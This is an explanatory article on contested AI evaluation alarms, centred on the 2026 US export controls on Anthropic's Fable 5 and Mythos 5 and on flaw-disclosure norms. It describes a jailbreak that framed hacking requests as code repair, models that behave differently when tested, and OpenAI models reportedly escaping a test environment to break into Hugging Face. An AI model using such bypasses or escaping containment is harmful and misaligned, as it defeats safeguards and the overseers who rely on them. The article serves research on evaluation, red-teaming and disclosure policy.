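# Contested early alarms from AI evaluations, and the release restrictions they trigger

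## What is an early alarm from an AI evaluation?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before release, and often keep testing afterwards. These tests, called evaluations, look for dangers such as skill at breaking into computer systems, knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a tendency to work around the developer's controls. An early alarm is a preliminary finding from an evaluation that a model may be dangerous, which a developer or government acts on before anyone has confirmed it. The alarm is contested when informed people disagree about whether the finding is true, how much it matters, or what should be done about it.

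The most prominent case dates from June 2026, when the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's protections. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls lasted 18 days.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on the misuse of models whose files anyone can download, describes the main methods. One is the automated question set, such as the VCT, a set of 322 scenario-based questions that PhD-level virologists wrote to test the know-how needed in a virology laboratory. Such sets are broad and easy to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists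 play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with a control group who do not, and treats the difference between the groups as evidence of what the model adds. The paper describes the field as methodologically immature and says many assessments are unclear about how evaluators carried them out.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop it from giving harmful help. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests and answers. A tester then looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these protections. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. A successful jailbreak may still not produce anything dangerous, because Anthropic sets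 its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the requests it is most concerned about.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why the two kinds of test need separate names. Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. A capability evaluation of the shared model would give one result for both products, but Amazon's finding concerned only Fable 5's safeguards.

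Safeguard tests can also miss problems. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argues that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can start innocently and change the context step by step.

### Thresholds and the burden of proof

A test result triggers action most cleanly when someone has decided beforehand how much danger is too much. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the if-then rule such a framework should follow. The developer picks a risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, and sets a threshold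 for it. If a model reaches that threshold, its protections must meet a set standard. For example, a hypothetical rule might require that if a model completes half of a list of hard hacking tasks, its safeguards must stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse it for hacking. A developer that cannot meet the standard should pause development or deployment until it can.

The published frameworks are much looser than this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Thresholds use words like "severe", and the clauses on serious steps such as pausing use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". The scoring involves subjective judgement, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. Still, with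 wording this vague, a developer and its critics can accept the same test result but disagree about whether it crosses a threshold.

They may also disagree about who has to prove what. One good demonstration, such as getting the model to write a working attack, is enough to show that a danger exists. Sometimes, though, the tests only fail to rule the danger out. A common argument for release, called an inability argument, is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This is hard to establish, since a tester who finds nothing may not have prompted the model well enough. A developer that cannot make the argument may restrict the model as a precaution, even though nobody has demonstrated any danger.

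The inability argument is weaker still when a model detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names the gap between how a model behaves under test and how it behaves in use, and offers a proof that test scores alone cannot identify that gap. A clean result is then weaker evidence than it looks. Other researchers can try to reproduce a demonstration and may settle the matter in an afternoon. When an evaluation instead fails to rule something out, only more and better testing can resolve the question, and such testing has no natural end.

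### Who raises alarms, and what restrictions follow

Early alarms are most likely to come from developers because, according to Business Standard, much of the testing still happens inside the companies. A business partner can also raise an alarm, as Amazon did, and so can an outside evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a staff member sent into Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Governments also have testers, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Few of these parties are disinterested. Developers earn money from releases, and Amazon builds its own models.

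The mildest restriction blocks only some requests. Fable 5, for example, passes a blocked request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Staged release, used for Mythos 5, gives the model to a few vetted users first and to others later, or perhaps never. A developer can also delay the whole launch. The most drastic step is suspension or recall, which takes a model away from people who already use it.

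Even mild measures have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it trained after Amazon's report flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Developers can recall a model only while they run it on their own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, nobody can switch off their copies, so an alarm has to come before release to do much good.

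### Four ways to dispute an alarm

People who reject an alarm may be making any of four separate objections.

The measurement behind an early alarm may be wrong. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, defines validity as how well a test measures what it claims to measure. To show that validity can be hard to achieve, it gives the example of evaluations of an AI system's values, which can produce very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design.

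An evaluation may measure a model's capability correctly even if the model gives no marginal uplift, meaning no help beyond what an attacker could already get from other tools. Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. But a lack of marginal uplift doesn't show that a model is safe, because the weaker tools may already be dangerous.

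Someone can also accept that the danger is real but object that the response is out of proportion. Anthropic complied with the June order but disagreed with the government, calling the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*).

A finding can also be correct at first and later go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Anthropic reports that after it trained its new classifier, the safeguards blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

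These objections need different evidence. Repeating the test helps check the measurement, and trying the same task on rival models helps check the uplift. Testing the current version shows whether the finding still holds. None of these tests can show that a recall was excessive, because that depends on the recall's downsides and on how much harm it could have prevented.

### False positives and misses

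A false positive is an alarm about a danger that is absent or too small to justify the response. A miss is a real danger that raised no alarm.

| | Danger real, and large enough to justify the response | Danger absent, or too small to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone raises an alarm** | True alarm | False positive |
| **Nobody raises an alarm** | Miss | Justified silence |

Real cases are hard to place in this table because its columns depend on a judgement about what a danger justifies. Two people who agree on every technical fact about a jailbreak may still put the alarm in different cells.

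Alarms that lead to a repair are especially hard to classify as true or false. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer blocks it, and no attack follows. The outcome would be the same whether the danger had never existed or the repair had removed it, so the absence of harm shows neither that the alarm was false nor that it prevented a disaster. Because that absence is evidence about the repaired model, judging the alarm requires someone to work out what an attacker could have done with the version the tester saw, or to find a comparable model that nobody repaired.

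Misses are easier to recognise, at least when harm follows. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The break-in made it obvious that the containment had failed. A tally that counts every visible harm as a miss, and every alarm followed by a quiet repair as a false positive, will make evaluators look worse than they are.

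### Why preliminary findings are common

Evaluators often have to report before they are sure, because they have little time with the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they lack the time to design new tests, build the supporting software that brings out a model's full ability, or rerun a failed test.

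Longer testing windows tie up the developer's staff and may delay a release, and the model can change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing a different model from the one released. But an evaluator who gets a worrying result on the last day of a one-week window must either report it unconfirmed or not report it at all.

Outside evaluators are also limited by their access to the model. Most have only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. No sample of prompts can cover everything a user might type, so results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting. Refusals are also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or a safeguard may be hiding it. Testing a version without safety training helps evaluators tell which is the case.

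Grey-box access shows evaluators some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, so they need fewer samples to get a steady estimate. It can also let them train the model further on their own data, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what it can do. White-box access shows them all of the internals. As of January 2026, the authors knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. They expect that evaluators with better access would overlook fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms, because they could re-run tests that made a model look more dangerous than it is. Even the lowest of the three access levels they propose includes 20 business days, several times what the Sonnet evaluators had.

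Developers decide most of this themselves. Anthropic's framework promises outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", as the study of embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues points out. An embedded assessment puts evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and the first ones were small. METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 consisted of one person for three weeks. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators at first had only two days on site. (The magazine's parent company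 is suing OpenAI.)

Conditions have since improved, though less than OpenAI had led people to expect. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. Another, Transluce, has agreed to a six-week pilot, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors may see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each needs. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual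 property or technical difficulty, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

Evaluators also face limits on what they may publish. When METR examined several developers' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

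## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was taken offline?

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent weeks attacking its safeguards alongside Anthropic's own staff. Together they put in thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government issued the directive in response to a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, and by that night Anthropic's customers had lost access to the model.

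Much of the detail about those days comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic and Amazon, who often contradict one another. The main documents are three Commerce Department letters, which journalists have seen, and public statements by Anthropic and officials.

### Distrust before the launch

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could fix their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 US technology and financial companies, including Amazon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post, describes how the programme's growth damaged trust. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which the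 administration approved. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, officials threatened Anthropic with export controls over that company's access. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off the access without any such threat. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was already pressing for emergency controls on Anthropic's models before Fable 5 came out.

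Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. The label barred military contractors from using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. Officials deny that the dispute influenced the June order. Critics suspected that it did, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

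On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for checking the most capable models. Developers would offer these models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

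A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials several times about the planned launch date, June 9, and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had warned at launch that no model could resist every jailbreak. Any government approval given before June 9 could not have taken account of what Amazon found afterwards.

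### How Amazon's finding reached the government

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after it went on sale. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, Anthropic's main cloud provider and one of its largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company.

The bypass presented the request as ordinary code repair. Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company later reported that Fable 5 identified several flaws this way and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and already known, but administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround unlocked the underlying model's full hacking ability.

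Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call already scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and also told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

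Other reports make Amazon's approach to officials look more deliberate. Axios' sources said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. According to Fox Business, officials said these five had found the workaround too. That would make the finding much harder to dismiss as one company's mistake. But the reports don't name the companies or describe their tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they reproduced Amazon's result or only passed on a concern.

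It is also unclear who started the inquiry. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Jassy was answering a question rather than volunteering a complaint about a company he had invested in. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations, which is consistent with either version.

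eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House then asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded a user could remove the safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, which is better sourced, partly supports this. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed attention, but did not say when. If the NSA did finish a review before the order, it had about a day, and it was reviewing the case for controls it reportedly already wanted. Its reported conclusion also does not settle the main disagreement, because Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed how much it mattered.

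S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a wider review across government departments and did not need one.

### The order of June 12

Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ, starting with the first phone call. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Both models were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30.

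Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico, as relayed by Nolan. A US official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Amodei, on Trump's instructions, to say that the company had to resolve the problem quickly and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way.

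Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Journalists who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts could be accurate, since Lutnick could name the users he feared without explaining why he feared them. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

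The next day, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a further explanation. One person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The letter's concern that foreign intelligence services might use a model is not evidence that one had done so. Without better evidence, the claim is too weak to explain the order.

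Under the order, Americans could keep using both models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

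The government seems to have wanted the models offline. After reading the letter, Amodei called Lutnick back and pointed out that it would force them offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. If the official is right, the wording about foreign nationals was a way to get the models withdrawn altogether, and a better system for checking nationality would not have satisfied the government.

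### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks made the administration's public case in a post on X on June 13. He co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was previously the White House's lead adviser on AI. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he presented the post as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. By that description, his account of what Amodei said was at least partly second-hand.

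The table compares the administration's account with Anthropic's. The administration's account comes from Sacks and an official who spoke to Fox Business. Anthropic's comes from its June 12 statement and a source close to the company who also spoke to Fox Business.

| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **What did officials ask for?** | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Sacks) | Take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (source close to the company) |
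| **What did they disclose?** | They warned Amodei about the jailbreak (Sacks) | No details in the first call (source); by that night, only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (statement) |
| **How did the company answer?** | Amodei refused (Sacks) | It never refused to fix anything (source) |
| **Was the flaw serious?** | Yes, because it gave access to a cyberweapon (Sacks) | No, it exposed minor flaws that other public models can find (statement) |
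| **Could officials reach Amodei?** | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (official) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (source) |

Anthropic's own statement supports part of the administration's version. On the night of the shutdown, the company argued that the finding was minor and did not justify a recall. This fits the complaint of a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who told Axios that Anthropic's position at the outset was "this is not a real issue". The models stayed online until the government compelled Anthropic to remove them. So there is good evidence that Anthropic declined to withdraw them voluntarily that afternoon.

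The evidence that Anthropic declined to repair the flaw is much weaker. People on the government's side describe the request differently. Sacks wrote of a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. The official who was the source for the first report of the order, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, spoke only of trying to get Anthropic to pause the release. Even if Sacks is right, Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, and the repair that eventually satisfied the government took more than two weeks, so the company could probably comply only by taking the model down. It could have refused to do that and still been willing to work on a repair. Amodei may also have rejected a repair, but the only public accounts of the relevant phone calls come from people with a side to defend.

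The letter, as journalists describe it, supports Anthropic's complaint that the government put little in writing. But Anthropic's claim about verbal evidence covers only what the government supplied. In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the order, and people familiar with Amazon say that Amazon had alerted Anthropic before Jassy's call. Anthropic may therefore have known a good deal about the technique by the time officials called, even if they told it nothing.

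By the next day Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She worked for neither side, though Anthropic chose to show her the report. That Sunday, more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their opinion is relevant to whether the finding was serious, but they could not know what Amodei had said on the phone.

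### Two weeks of talks in Washington

It was not clear at first what Anthropic had to do to get its models back online. On June 12 an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, which Anthropic could do little about. Sacks wrote the next day that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Press accounts soon reported that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect safeguards were out of reach, a change of attitude from Anthropic might be enough.

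Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. On Monday the technical staff met with Cairncross and officials at the Commerce Department. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday, with the controls still in place.

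The talks resumed and became more technical. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already fixed the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA told the company that the changes were not good enough, and it made more. The heads of the various agencies then gave their approval one by one.

Anthropic describes CAISI's view differently. It says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought this of the safeguards as a whole and still found that they did too little against Amazon's technique. However, both descriptions come from parties to the dispute, and each party reports only the part of CAISI's judgement that suits it. On June 27, reporters at Bloomberg and Axios still could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy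 the government. Three days later, the company explained that it had trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique.

The sources also disagree about whether a change of negotiator helped. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said that Amodei took a hands-off role and that this reduced friction. One of Axios' sources denied that Amodei had ever stepped aside, and said that Brown was valuable because he could go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Lutnick addressed the June 12 order to Amodei and the later letters to Brown.

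### The return of the models

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations listed in an attachment to his letter, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

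Mythos 5 could return before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards to begin with, because the government could control its risk by choosing who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so officials had to rely on its safeguards, in which Amazon had found a flaw.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic made commitments about security and future cooperation. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke those commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide through its own services on July 1, but customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to turn it back on.

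News reports give different lengths for the episode because they count different things. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) gives 18 days, which is how long the controls lasted, from June 12 to June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days. Axios wrote of a 20-day showdown, which is right if June 12 and July 1 both count as full days. None of these figures fits Mythos 5. The organisations on Lutnick's list were cleared to use it after two weeks, but when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

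## Who should hear of a finding first?

Within two days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon had told both Anthropic and the White House about its finding. The AI industry has no agreed rule on whether a tester should tell both the developer and the government, or on how long a developer should have to respond before anyone else hears. Software security has had such rules for years. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually report it privately to the maker, set a deadline for fixing it, and then publish what they found, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

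The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and software makers, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first contacting the maker, whether or not a fix is ready. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days before giving details, so that users can install the fix. When attackers are already using the flaw, the team's deadline drops to seven days.

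Private notice hides the flaw from attackers while the maker works on a fix. The deadline pushes makers to address flaws they would otherwise leave alone. Publication then lets customers protect themselves and other researchers check the finding. In June, the government acted before anyone had published Amazon's report. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, said in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. By her account, the colleagues who joined her in asking the government to lift the export controls had not read it.

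### How AI differs from ordinary software

Developers of closed models can change a model for every user at once, sometimes within hours, without anyone having to install a patch. A 90-day wait would therefore be far too long for a serious jailbreak. But the quickest fixes are crude, such as blocking a whole class of requests. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 took more than two weeks.

It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but Amazon's technique relied on asking the model to fix code, which is what defenders want it to do. Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully remove this behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique, though it also interfered with some harmless coding work. Even after a repair, a slightly different prompt may get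 through, and the original prompt would show attackers where to start. Testers may therefore need to withhold exact prompts for longer than the general finding.

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on others, so a tester who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed. Software companies have faced this problem too. Moussouris traces disclosure among many companies to a flaw that the researcher Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system. In 2008 the affected companies prepared their patches in secret and released them together. AI developers seldom cooperate in this way. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when competing models could plausibly have the same flaw.

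A deadline does much less good for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair downloaded copies. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a public trial of flaw reporting on OLMo, an unusually open language model. OLMo's developers changed the documentation to rule out some uses, such as legal advice, and expected the reports to improve the next version. Neither step stops someone from misusing an old copy. The paper also acknowledges that disclosure warns users and companies building on a model but shows attackers unfixed flaws. With open weights, only the people running the copies can add protections, so they have a strong claim to hear of flaws early, even though some of them may be attackers.

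### Standard reports and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that testers use a standard report, that developers accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect the people who send them, and that a shared system pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a working version of the standard report and the shared system, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

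A person filing a report first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. Those answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, though a reporter can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the report or have the site send it to chosen developers, security agencies and incident databases. The site does not store reports centrally because a central store would be a tempting target for attackers.

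The standard form also collects details that other forms leave out. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the exact model, its version and whether the tester used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name. For a finding like Amazon's, these details could determine which safeguards the tester faced. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the finding or was about to, but only the forms from CERT and Google covered this.

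Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by using it to report real flaws they had already found. Its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also did not build it to prepare submissions for regulators, so it does not settle when a government should be told of a finding.

Testers need legal protection as well, because jailbreaking a model may break the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a commitment not to sue or otherwise punish people who test in good faith. *To Err is AI* recommends one for independent testing even where a developer has no reporting programme. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, so that careless ones would remain liable. That condition seems sensible for hacking tests, since a successful tester may have a working attack.

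### Developer first, or government first?

Going straight to the government makes the most sense when people outside the company are in immediate danger. Officials can warn banks or power companies, and they may know which hostile groups want this kind of tool. A tester may also fear that the developer will play down the finding to protect a product launch. Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, and a tester who disagreed would have had good reason to want a second opinion from someone with no financial stake in Fable 5.

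The main argument for telling the developer first is that it helps establish the facts. The developer can rerun the prompts, search its records for other people using the technique and start a repair the same day. Officials who hear first may have to act on a description they haven't tested. Their legal powers are also blunt, since an export control can take a model offline but can't retrain a classifier. An early public warning may alarm customers over a trivial flaw, or send attackers looking for a serious one.

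A tester can also tell both the developer and the government, as Amazon did. The problem in June was that Anthropic and the government had so little time to compare evidence before the order. A reasonable default would be to tell the developer first and, for a serious jailbreak, allow a few days to respond. The tester should tell the government at once if attackers are already using the technique or if the developer does not respond. That report should go to an agency with staff who can rerun the test, such as CAISI, rather than to a cabinet secretary. If the tester and the developer still disagree at the deadline, the tester could send CAISI the finding with the developer's reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar process for audits, giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions.

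### Conflicts of interest

Amazon had conflicting interests in Fable 5. It lost money when the model went offline because it invests in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, but it may also have gained because it develops competing ones. Its motives are therefore a poor guide to whether the finding was right. Google is in a similar position, since it makes the Gemini models and is one of Anthropic's backers (Eadicicco, 2025, *Anthropic says its new AI model can work almost an entire workday*). Both companies are also helping Anthropic draft a common scale for jailbreak severity.

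Anthropic was judging an adverse finding about its own product, using its own tests and an outside expert it had chosen. That expert, Moussouris, had ties to both sides of the dispute because she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her company specialises in coordinating the disclosure of flaws, so she has a professional interest in how companies handle them.

The government may not have been neutral either. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner, who said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether security concerns were behind the order. Warner is a Democrat and a political opponent of the administration, and suspicion about its motives does not show that the jailbreak was harmless.

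Professional evaluators can have conflicts too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, a standard Accenture would not meet.

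Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a friendly auditor. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. One-off reports like Amazon's could at least list the reporter's ties to the developer and its competitors. A test that a disinterested group can repeat is still better protection than any declaration of interests.

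### Keeping testers willing to report

Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a model that many security workers used to protect their systems. The next company to find a jailbreak may worry that reporting it will take a useful tool away from its staff, upset a business partner or make it responsible for a government decision it did not ask for. A smaller research group may worry more about losing access to the developer's models. Testers would have less to fear if they knew beforehand who would read a report and what response each level of danger was likely to trigger. It would also help if the report stated what the tester had not shown, so that readers could not turn a narrow finding into a sweeping one.

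Anonymity would protect some reporters, but only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow it. Anonymity also hides reporters' conflicts of interest. A coordinator such as CERT could address this by checking the reporter's identity and disclosing any relevant ties without the name.

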